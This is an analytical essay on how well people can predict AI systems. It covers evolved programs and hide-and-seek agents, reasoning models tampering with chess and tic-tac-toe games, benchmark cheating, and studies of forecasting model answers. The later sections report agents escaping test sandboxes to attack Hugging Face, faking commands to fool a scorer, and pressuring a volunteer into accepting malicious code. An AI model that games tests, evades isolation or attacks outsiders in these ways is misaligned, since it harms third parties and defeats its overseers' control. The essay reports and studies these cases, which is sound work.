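The researchers tracked how far the players moved the boxes and how many they locked, but surfing caused only a slight increase in box movement. New skills didn't always change the teams' scores either. Someone who looked only at these numbers could easily have missed surfing, which is obvious in the videos.

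The training arena also affected whether the later strategies appeared. With randomly placed walls, the players went through all six stages, even with only one player on each side. Without walls, teams of one to three players went through four stages, and single players went through two. The rule about movement was presumably the same in the simpler arenas, so surfing may have been possible there without any player discovering it. If a system does nothing surprising in a simple setting, that is therefore weak evidence that all its options are known.

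In one variant, the hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food, and the researchers expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders pushed the immobilized seekers into a corner and trapped them there with boxes. Baker and colleagues call this "completely surprising". The outcome was easier to predict than the method, since a forecast that the hiders would find some way to protect the food would have been right.

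Neither these players nor the evolved circuits were smarter than the people who made them. Baker told Quanta Magazine that he considered the players "so far from anything we would consider intelligent or sentient". But the players had practiced for 380 million games before surfing appeared. That is about 91 billion time steps, which would take a person nearly 2,900 years at one step per second.

Vinge's principle therefore doesn't explain the surprise, which probably came from the number of possibilities the players tried. Surfing is easy to understand once someone has seen it, and a designer who had spent a day looking for ways to abuse the movement rule might well have thought of it.

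Baker and colleagues think the players probably won't go beyond six strategies in this arena. They may be right, but they had earlier expected only four, and the players found two more.

### Tampering with a chess game

The players in hide-and-seek stayed within the rules of the simulator, but some language models have tampered with the game they were playing. In a 2025 study for Palisade Research, Bondarenko and colleagues told models to win at chess against a strong engine. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), a paper on cheating in cybersecurity tests, reports that OpenAI's o3 tampered in 88% of runs. o3 is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem before it answers. Some reasoning models tampered by default when outmatched, whereas chat models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after explicit nudging.

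The rules of chess don't mention tampering, but the researchers had thought of it. Malmqvist (2025), in *Winning at All Cost*, says that the Palisade team, like him, set out to create a simple environment that would bring out such behaviour. The test could show how often a model would take an option that its makers might not have wanted.

Once someone has measured a rate like 88%, the choice between playing and tampering is fairly easy to forecast. A predictor who expects o3 to tamper 88% of the time under the same conditions would average about 0.53 bits of surprise per run, roughly half that of a coin toss. A predictor who considered only legal moves would have given tampering zero probability.

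Malmqvist tried something similar with tic-tac-toe, but he only described a game in progress to three reasoning models and asked what they would do next. The model was playing X and couldn't win on its next move. O had two ways to complete a line and X could block only one, so X would lose to a perfect opponent. The description also included the files that stored the board and ran the game, and listed editing them among the available actions. This table gives the percentage of each model's answers that proposed editing a file.

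| Instruction to the model | o1 | o3-mini | r1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Aim to win | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Do anything to win | 28% | 62% | 36% |
| Be evil and aim to win | 11% | 75% | 48% |
| Always find a creative way to win | 63% | 80% | 81% |
| Never consider a move that leads to a loss | 3% | 0% | 0% |

The wording of the instruction mattered more than the choice of model. A predictor who had tested these models only with the plain instruction to win would have expected almost no tampering. Given the last instruction, the models proposed leaving the game in more than half of their answers.

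These figures can't show what the models would do in a real game, since nothing they proposed took effect. Malmqvist also acknowledges that describing the files and how to edit them may have prompted the models to propose doing so, and that he didn't test any people for comparison. A person told to find a creative way to win a hopeless game might reasonably take that as permission to break the rules.

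In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection to a different chess test, published by Valentine in 2026. That test asked models to beat the best chess algorithms, which left it unclear whether the models could use a chess engine themselves. Phan and colleagues repeated the test but changed one sentence so that the models had to show their chess ability against other players, and cheating fell sharply. This suggests that some apparent cheating comes from a different reading of the task, though the result doesn't directly test Palisade's study.

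Misunderstanding what the user wants probably doesn't explain all of these cases. *Every Model Cheats* reports that the evaluation group METR found models sometimes gamed its tests while showing awareness that the user wouldn't want this. METR saw such behaviour in 0.7% of runs on its general tasks and more than 30% on research engineering tasks, so the rate on one kind of task is a poor guide to the rate on another.

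*CheatBench* also includes a board-game test, in which models play chess or Go against another model from a favourable position. A file in their workspace shows how to reach a strong engine. Asking the engine for help counts as cheating, though it doesn't involve altering the game. Among nine current AI agents, the cheating rate ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 100% for Grok 4.7, with GPT-6 Astra at 25%.

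A model's behaviour in the board games didn't predict its behaviour elsewhere. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 2% of those games but in every episode of a test where it prepared documents for clients and could read a competitor's work. Phan and colleagues also warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they had planted. A benchmark of this kind measures how often agents use options its designers have thought of, so it can't bound how often they use options nobody has listed.

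Designers can make a domain narrower by removing options, but only the options they know about. *Every Model Cheats* cites a test of 13 models that used software tools, in which closing loopholes cut cheating by 87.7%.

### Why collections of surprises can mislead

Stories about programs that surprised their designers are easy to find, partly because researchers have sought them out. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for people who evolve computer programs, simulated creatures and robots. They compiled 32 anecdotes from the 90 submissions into what they call a "greatest hits" collection.

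In a 1997 university class, students' programs competed at five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. An evolved player won many games by playing moves extremely far away. Its opponents tried to enlarge their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed. In another case, researchers scored evolved programs by comparing their output with files containing the right answers. One program deleted the files, and the scoring system then gave perfect marks to it and to the other candidates.

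A collection like this can't show how often surprises happen, because it leaves out the ordinary runs. Ninety submissions could come from 9,000 experiments if one in a hundred produced a story worth sending in, or from 180 if half did. Lehman and colleagues say that the variety of their anecdotes shows how common and widespread surprises are. The stories come from more than 50 researchers and many kinds of problem, so they do show that surprises are widespread, but they are much weaker evidence that surprises are common.

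The evolved radio is well known, but the same experiment also produced ten oscillators of the kind Layzell wanted. Bird and Layzell don't say how many of the other runs ended in radios, so the rate of surprises is uncertain even here, where the number of runs is known.

Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers often treat a surprise as a nuisance, fix the bug and publish only the repaired experiment. Most of the stories they collected had spread by word of mouth. Published results may therefore understate how often programs exploit mistakes, even though a collection of the best stories exaggerates it.

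A single reliable anecdote can refute a claim that something is impossible. One team evolved gaits for a simulated six-legged robot and sorted them by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They assumed that no gait could keep all six feet off the ground the whole time. The algorithm found one, in which the robot turned onto its back and walked on its elbows. That result disproved the assumption, regardless of how many ordinary gaits the same search had produced.

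It is harder to judge how surprising these results were. Lehman and colleagues warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an event was more predictable than it was. A reader who already knows about the elbows may find the robot's solution obvious. The researchers' memories can be unreliable too. Baker and colleagues report their expectations in the same paper as their results. A list of strategies written down before training would have been better evidence of what they expected.

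If a program gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, and nobody examines how it works, people can mistake it for an ordinary success. The circuits that picked up radio waves scored well, and it took an oscilloscope to show that they weren't oscillating steadily.

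## Language models answering questions: how well people predict them

A language model can surprise its users just by answering a question. Users can ask it anything they can put into words, so nobody can list the questions in advance. The gap in ability between the model and its user also changes from one question to the next. A grandmaster facing a strong chess engine is the weaker player for the whole game, but a language model may answer one question far better than its user could and then make a mistake she would never have made.

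Vinge's principle applies only to questions that the model answers better than the person predicting it. A historian, for example, can't predict what a correct answer about organic chemistry will contain. In her own subject, she may know the correct answer but not whether the model will give it, just as a chess engine can't predict which mistake a weaker player will make next.

Forecasting whether an answer will be right is also different from forecasting the answer itself. Suppose a user asks a four-option question in a field he knows nothing about, and thinks the model has an 80% chance of getting it right. This outcome prediction may be a good one, but he still has to give each option 25%, so the model's choice will carry 2 bits of surprise. An expert who gives the model the same chance of being right, but knows that the answer is B, can put 80% on B. If she divides the remaining 20% evenly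 among the other three options, she should expect about 1 bit of surprise.

Carlini (2023) turned the first kind of forecast into a public game, *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, in which players guess how well OpenAI's GPT-4 will do on various questions. He had the impression that most people who speak confidently about language models' abilities don't know what current models can do. Several research groups have tested such forecasts more formally.

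### Guessing from one answer to the next

Nobody can try a model on every question, so users have to generalise from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, surveyed people online to find out how they generalise. Each respondent estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. The respondent then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 pairs of estimates, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law to logic puzzles.

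For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs likely to change people's estimates, and used more of those. People seemed to react more strongly to mistakes. BERT's predicted chance of a revision averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

BERT's forecasts of these revisions were fairly accurate, so people generalise in regular ways. To find out whether they generalise correctly, Vafa and colleagues compared BERT's estimates of people's beliefs with the actual answers of eight models. If b is the believed chance of success, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score for each question is

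y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

The researchers rescaled the total so that a perfect forecaster would get 1. A larger α puts more weight on the model's wrong answers and represents a more cautious user, who relies on the model only if they believe its chance of success is at least α/(1 + α). This table gives the scores for four of the models at three of these thresholds.

| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
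|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 fits people's beliefs best when both kinds of error matter equally, and worst when wrong answers do great harm. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence. But the gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca in the last column is only 0.013, and the scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions.

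The evidence that people are overconfident about all of the models is firmer. A forecaster who gave every question a 50% chance of being answered correctly would score 0.5 in every column, but people's estimated beliefs score well below that for every model in the two high-stakes columns. At the 99% threshold, nearly all the weight falls on wrong answers, and the scores imply that people would have given GPT-4 a little over a 60% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong, and Alpaca about the same.

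The score rewards exaggeration. If a model gets 80% of questions right, a user who says 80% every time scores 0.68 at the first threshold, while one who says 100% every time scores 0.8. Vafa and colleagues also used a measure based on surprise, which doesn't have this flaw, and got similar results.

A hypothetical case in the study shows how a better model can be less useful to its users. One model can do arithmetic and nothing else. Another can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who tries the first model learns to ask it only about arithmetic, and always gets right answers. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all three subjects. If the user asks about each equally often, a third of the answers will be wrong.

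Real models have gaps at least as odd. Llama-2 (70B) correctly worked out which position one football player held after a series of swaps, but got an almost identical question wrong. Survey respondents who saw a correct answer to the first question raised their estimates of the chance that the second would be answered correctly.

These results describe people who had seen a single answer from a model they couldn't identify, while regular users see many more. Vafa and colleagues expected people's generalisations to change with experience and recommended repeating the survey over time, but there seems to be no published repeat with models from 2025 or 2026.

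### Easy questions and unexpected errors

A user who hasn't seen a model answer anything similar can still predict whether it will answer correctly from how hard the question looks. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested this rule on several families of models in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Nature, 2024). The rule works on average, since questions that people find easy also tend to be easier for the models. But models that were larger and trained further to be helpful still made errors on easy questions, and people supervising them could miss those errors, so users had no range of easy questions where they could count on the answers.

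Difficulty can help a user rank questions by how likely the model is to get them wrong, but it doesn't give a level below which the model makes no errors. Suppose a model gets 40% of hard questions wrong and 1% of easy ones. A user who asks 100 hard questions and 900 easy ones, and checks only the answers to the hard ones, will catch about 40 errors and miss about nine.

A refusal lets users see that a model has reached its limit, and the newer models gave them less of this warning. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, who leads a research group on AI and data at the Open University of Catalonia, told Science Media Centre Spain that the larger models did better on difficult tasks but tended to give plausible wrong answers where they might have avoided the question.

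The researchers later published dozens more examples, which they describe as anecdotal, from o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The examples show that the problem persisted in those models, but not whether it had become more or less common. Newer models have since replaced all four.

### Whether explanations help

Language models can also explain their answers, and a good explanation should help a user predict the next answer. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which it didn't. GPT-4 answered that a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich was hard to get in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that it wasn't hard to find there.

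To test this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and explain their answers. The same two models then wrote ten related questions for each explanation. Three people judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each new question and, if so, which one. For example, an explanation of why pigs can eat meat implies nothing about whether they can use chopsticks. About 59% of the new questions had an implied answer.

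The models' actual answers matched the implied ones about 77% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84% for GPT-4, compared with 50% by chance. On a second task, choosing which of two replies people would prefer, the figures were 85 to 86% for GPT-3.5 and 92 to 93% for GPT-4. Those figures don't measure human prediction, because GPT-4 replaced the human judges.

It made no clear difference to how well an explanation predicted further answers whether the model wrote its reasoning before the answer or explained the answer afterwards. That is odd if the written reasoning produces the answer. People also rated how factually correct and logical each explanation was, and these ratings had almost no correlation (0.01) with how well the explanation predicted further answers. Two people's ratings of the same explanation had a correlation of 0.39, so noise in the ratings can't account for all of the lack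 of correlation.

Chen and colleagues didn't ask anyone to predict the answers without an explanation, so their figures can't show how much the explanations helped. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a two-phase experiment to test whether a model's explanations help people and language models predict its answers.

An explanation's effect on people's confidence matters as well as its effect on their accuracy. If it made them more confident but no more accurate, they would rely more on forecasts that hadn't improved.

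### Predicting success from what a question demands

A program can also forecast a model's success if it has enough of the model's past results. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wanted forecasts for single questions, which average scores can't provide. For example, the model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a well-known mathematics exam, but that score doesn't show which questions it will get wrong.

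The researchers wrote scales for 18 demands that a question can make, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and how long a competent person would need to answer. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more". A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for working with quantities. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess, which is 75% for a question with four options.

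GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, used these scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions and may contain several tasks. On a sample of questions, GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with ratings that five people had agreed on.

The same scales can measure a model's ability, which is the level at which it gets half the questions right, counting only questions that have no higher demand on another scale. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it will usually get such questions right at level 3 and get more than half of them wrong at level 5.

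For each of 15 language models, the researchers trained a separate program, called an assessor, to estimate the model's chance of answering a question correctly. The assessor learned from the 19 numbers for each question and a record of whether the model had answered correctly, and was then used on questions that weren't in its training data. The researchers compared it with two other assessors that used the text of the question. One was a fine-tuned language model, and the other used a simpler numerical summary of the words.

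The table shows how well each assessor separated the questions a model got right from those it got wrong. The score is the probability that, given one random question of each kind, the assessor assigns a higher chance of success to the one the model got right. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| Questions to predict | Rated demands | Fine-tuned language model | Summary of the words |
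|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| From benchmarks left out of training | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned language model predicted success just as well as the assessor based on rated demands. The demand-based assessor did better on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. On the new benchmarks, predictions from the summary of the words were slightly worse than guessing. The demand-based assessor also stayed well calibrated, as its predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

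The decline was steeper for some of the strongest models. For o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, the score fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell from 0.882 to 0.826. Zhou and colleagues think that the benchmarks contain too few questions hard enough for the best models to fail, and that the training data don't cover many combinations of demands. They expect better coverage to raise prediction accuracy on new tasks to the level on familiar ones, but they haven't shown this.

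The assessor for o1 is a clear case of predicting a more capable system. GPT-4o answered only 71.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 84.3% for o1, but its ratings of the questions still helped predict where o1 would succeed. The assessor forecasts only whether an answer will be right, so this doesn't conflict with Vinge's principle. The assessor also needs many of o1's past answers, and the researchers needed the correct answers to grade them.

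A model's abilities also don't determine what it will choose to do. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, by one of the researchers, suggests extending the scales to propensities, a system's tendencies to behave in certain ways.

### Comparing people with the assessor

Nobody has had people and an assessor predict the same answers, so their accuracy can't be compared directly. The survey of human beliefs and the assessor study used different questions, models and scores. BERT's score of 0.81 on the survey data measures how well it predicted people's changes of mind, not how well people predicted a language model, so comparing it with the assessor's 0.84 doesn't show whether people or the assessor predict better.

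In the tests on familiar tasks, the assessor also learned from about 14,500 graded answers by the model it was predicting, while the survey respondents had seen one answer. People given the same graded answers might do much better, particularly if they could look up the ratings too. Still, the evidence suggests that a program trained on many of a model's answers makes useful forecasts about single questions, and that people who have seen very few are too confident.

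As models become more accurate, a crude forecast scores better even if the forecaster understands them no better. Someone who always predicted success would have been right about GPT-3.5 on 41.4% of these questions and about o1 on 84.3%. A forecaster who knew only these averages would expect 0.98 bits of surprise per question for GPT-3.5 and 0.63 for o1, but still couldn't tell which of o1's answers to check.

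### Better answers and inconsistent ones

A prediction of the answer itself can fail because the model found a better answer than the predictor could, as AlphaZero did when it played moves that grandmasters missed. It can also fail because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they may answer the same question differently on different runs.

Asking the question many times helps separate these causes. Suppose a model answers A in 60% of runs, B in 25% and C in 15%. A predictor who knows these rates exactly can't expect a match rate above 60% and will average 1.35 bits of surprise, and knowing more about the subject won't help. If the model answers A every time and the predictor expected B, the predictor misjudged the model and could have done better. Someone still has to check whether A is correct, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

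Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error comes from inconsistency. They divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 if all the error comes from scatter around a correct average.

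The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tests included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, programming tasks, and questions about AI safety. In the science and general-knowledge tests, they also varied the worked examples that came before each question, so some of the variation in those results reflects the models' sensitivity to the surrounding text as well as the randomness in how they choose words.

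Error-incoherence was higher on questions that models reasoned about for longer. Those questions also tended to be harder, so the researchers compared different runs on the same question. For each science question, they split each model's runs at that model's median reasoning length. The longer runs were more incoherent, though about equally accurate. The same was true of programming runs with more actions.

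Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy general-knowledge questions, but on the hardest ones their incoherence stayed level or rose, though the rise was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to copy a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

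### What error-incoherence leaves open

Hägele and colleagues infer that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The results support this only in part, because the tasks had clear right answers and the researchers believe the models' training objectives matched what people wanted on them. Where training objectives differ from what people want, the researchers worry that systematic error would come to dominate as models improve.

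Error-incoherence is also easy to misread because it measures variance as a share of the error. In the programming tests, the researchers recorded which automatic checks a model's code passed. If the code fails a check in a proportion e of runs, the error on that check is e, the bias² is e² and the variance is e(1 − e), so the error-incoherence is 1 − e. A model that fails the check every time scores 0, and one that fails it in only 10% of runs scores 0.9. The second model is much better, and anyone who predicts that it will pass will be right 90% of the time.

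Incoherence can therefore rise temporarily as models improve. If a small model always fails a check and a larger one passes it half the time, incoherence on that check rises from 0 to 0.5, and a predictor's surprise about the result rises from 0 to 1 bit. If a still larger model always passes, the surprise returns to 0. This might explain some of the rise on the hardest questions. It doesn't explain the finding about longer reasoning, because the questions with longer reasoning had lower accuracy, which by itself would tend to reduce incoherence.

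The programming test also measures only results. Two runs can produce quite different code that passes the same checks, and they count as identical. High error-incoherence in that test therefore means that the results are erratic, which is a more serious problem for a predictor than varied steps.

Combining several answers reduces the inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to group size, so averaging four answers cut it to a quarter, but the bias stayed the same. The average is therefore more predictable than a single answer, even when the model is consistently wrong. This works because o4-mini can start each question afresh. A system that has already sent an email or deleted a file usually can't undo the step and try again.

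## AI agents on the open internet in 2026

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running commands on a computer or using websites. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, the agent must exploit a given weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking and relied on isolation to keep the tests safe.

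### What OpenAI assumed about isolation

Each agent ran in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. OpenAI intended the sandboxes to have no direct internet connection and the agents to have no contact with one another. But agents often need extra software, so OpenAI let them download it from Artifactory, a store of software packages inside its own network. OpenAI wrote in its August 2026 technical report that its controls balanced security against usefulness, given what it understood about the threat at the time.

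The isolation was supposed to prevent agents from reaching the internet or each other, whatever they tried. It could do so only if Artifactory did nothing except hand out packages, but agents could also leave text there for other agents to find and exploit its flaws to reach outside addresses. OpenAI had made a mistake similar to that of the researchers who accidentally evolved a radio. Their circuits used laboratory equipment that nobody had counted as part of the experiment.

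Some of the tasks also seem to have been impossible, as the ExploitGym paper had warned. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages to each other, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as one that some model had solved.

### What the agents did

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and records. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

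On 8 July, OpenAI began experiments with tens of thousands of agents. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and others on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. That evening, an agent with an impossible task used Artifactory to ask for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found this improvised message board and joined in. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

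The agents divided up the work. One of them sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Over the next three days, agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to gain more access. About 700 agents took part. According to OpenAI, they went from running code on one part of the system to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

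How well anyone could have predicted whether an agent would join the attack depends on what they knew about that agent. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than about 3.5% of them joined, so someone who read a randomly chosen agent's records would probably have seen nothing of the attack. But 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of those quickly joined. Someone who knew that an agent was active on the board could therefore have been fairly confident that it would take part.

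### Why they attacked Hugging Face

Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI's technical report similarly says that they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online.

METR found that, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They held back because they believed the automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. METR thinks the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer worked.

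As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents were worried about, so they could have submitted the flags and passed. Someone who knew the agents' goal, their abilities and the real scoring rules would have had good reason to expect the agents to cheat quickly and quietly. To predict an attack on another company, that person would also have had to know that the agents were wrong about how they would be scored, apparently because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym.

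The agents didn't reach their goal either. METR found no general method of fooling the scorer that worked by 13 July. Unlike the friend driving to the airport, who knew the city, these agents were wrong about how the test worked. Knowing their goal and abilities therefore wasn't enough to predict the outcome.

METR's explanation seems better supported than the first public accounts because it draws on the agents' own messages and about 1,300 records of their reasoning and actions. The two explanations may fit different agents, since OpenAI describes some that, before the attack, asked for material related to the evaluation. METR had to rely on AI agents it calls "often-unreliable" to read most of the records. About 7% of the records contained faked commands, which agents had inserted while testing ways to deceive the scorer. The fakes METR noticed were small and obvious, but it couldn't rule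 out others.

METR's investigation also left out how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR also wanted such investigations to determine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, but this one didn't cover that question.

### What anyone had foreseen

Because of hindsight bias, only predictions people wrote down beforehand should count. By that test, people had foreseen the general kind of failure. Researchers had known for at least a decade that AI systems find unintended ways to score well, and models had already tampered with a chess game. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, covered agents used in February and March. URIBurner's summary of it, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, says agents cheated in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more.

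Other tests had been more reassuring. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* describes a December 2025 report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). None of the models AISI had tested showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour, though it said such behaviour needed tracking. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) reported no confirmed case of four leading models sabotaging safety research. These results gave a forecaster little reason to expect July's attack on another company. They don't conflict with it, because they concerned earlier models and, in the second case, a different kind of misbehaviour.

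For the other parts of the incident, the best evidence comes from events that OpenAI later reconstructed from its own records.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file |
| 13 May | Another agent looks for the same file on Hugging Face, using somebody's exposed credentials |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory, and around this time a team at OpenAI notices messages and forbidden internet access |
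| 27 June | Staff investigate an alert, link it to agents using Artifactory as a message board, and let the test continue |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of Artifactory, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume with a rebuilt Artifactory |

Agents had therefore directed a few actions at Hugging Face two months before the attack, but these occurred among a vast number of training runs. No published forecast seems to have named Hugging Face as a likely target. A forecaster who had thought about where agents might look for help with a test could reasonably have included it, along with many other sites. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later reported limited use of four accounts on other outside services.

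OpenAI had also seen agents cooperate before July, and had trained the internal model to work with other agents, though through an official tool. After the incident, it reviewed one of the training runs behind that model and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had risen sharply during training. Nobody had measured this in time to use it in a forecast.

The scale seems to have surprised everyone. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack together, so nobody had an earlier case from which to estimate how many would join. The number of agents launched set an upper limit in the tens of thousands, but nobody could have predicted from that limit that 700 would join.

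The decision of 27 June is the clearest sign of misjudgement, because staff made it before they knew what would follow. They had found both the message board and an unexpected route through the network, and advised that the test didn't need to stop. How serious the mistake was depends partly on how often similar alerts had been harmless. The decision would look much more reasonable after 200 harmless alerts than if this had been the first alert.

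### Prediction or ordinary security

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings. That suggests an ordinary security failure. Many agents had used the same password for Artifactory, the tests depended on a shared service with a route to the internet, and staff let a suspicious run continue. OpenAI writes that such groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions".

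However, the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, and OpenAI describes their coordination as unexpected. OpenAI removed the shared password and blocked the known flaws before restarting the tests, but the agents found another way out within about a day.

Defenders can protect a system without guessing which flaw an attacker will find, by assuming that any complicated service has flaws and not depending on just one service. OpenAI didn't do this, so the incident was a failure of security. But how much protection a company uses depends on what it thinks its agents are able and inclined to do, and OpenAI's estimate was too low. It needed a better prediction of its agents' general capabilities and tendencies, not of their exact moves.

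In another incident that summer, Anthropic had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. The models didn't have to break out of any isolation to reach it.

The order of events makes it hard to believe that this attack was a stunt to show off powerful new models. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only on 20 July, after investigating an alert about its own network. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators suspected that the year's incidents were stunts of this kind.

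### Ten runs out of 122

The Hugging Face incident can't show how often agents do this kind of thing, because it was one connected event. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes another set of hacking tests in which investigators counted both the runs that went wrong and those that didn't. AISI ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks. It deliberately gave the models open internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

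In nine runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of GPT-5.6 Sol, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure a project volunteer to approve the code. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that agents came close to succeeding in several cases.

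Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in 21% of its runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be between 11% and 35%. The five models with no such actions could still have an average rate of up to about 7%. These ranges are too narrow because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages for others working on the same problem, and later agents found and reused accounts it had created. Most of the actions came from a single line of activity.

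The conditions also make it hard to apply the rate elsewhere. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to think it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task. Agents also broke the limits in runs where they had what they needed, so the error can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI says the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and listed several systems as off limits. But AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet. AISI says the need for such a warning hadn't previously been clear with models trained to behave well.

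AISI says it didn't expect the agents to use their internet access against real people. The incidents took place between 25 and 28 July, a few days after OpenAI publicly disclosed its own, so AISI had a recent example of agents attacking outsiders during a hacking test but little time to act on it. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and admits it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

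According to AISI's technical paper, as quoted by Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. The 21% rate may be weak evidence of how it would behave in ordinary work if it thought they were part of the exercise, but is more worrying if it knew they were real.

### GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

AISI then built a simulation to test for the same kind of behaviour without involving real people. It counted how often a model, without being asked, completed a supply-chain attack, which means getting malicious code into software that others use. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model first received a summary of earlier failed attempts.

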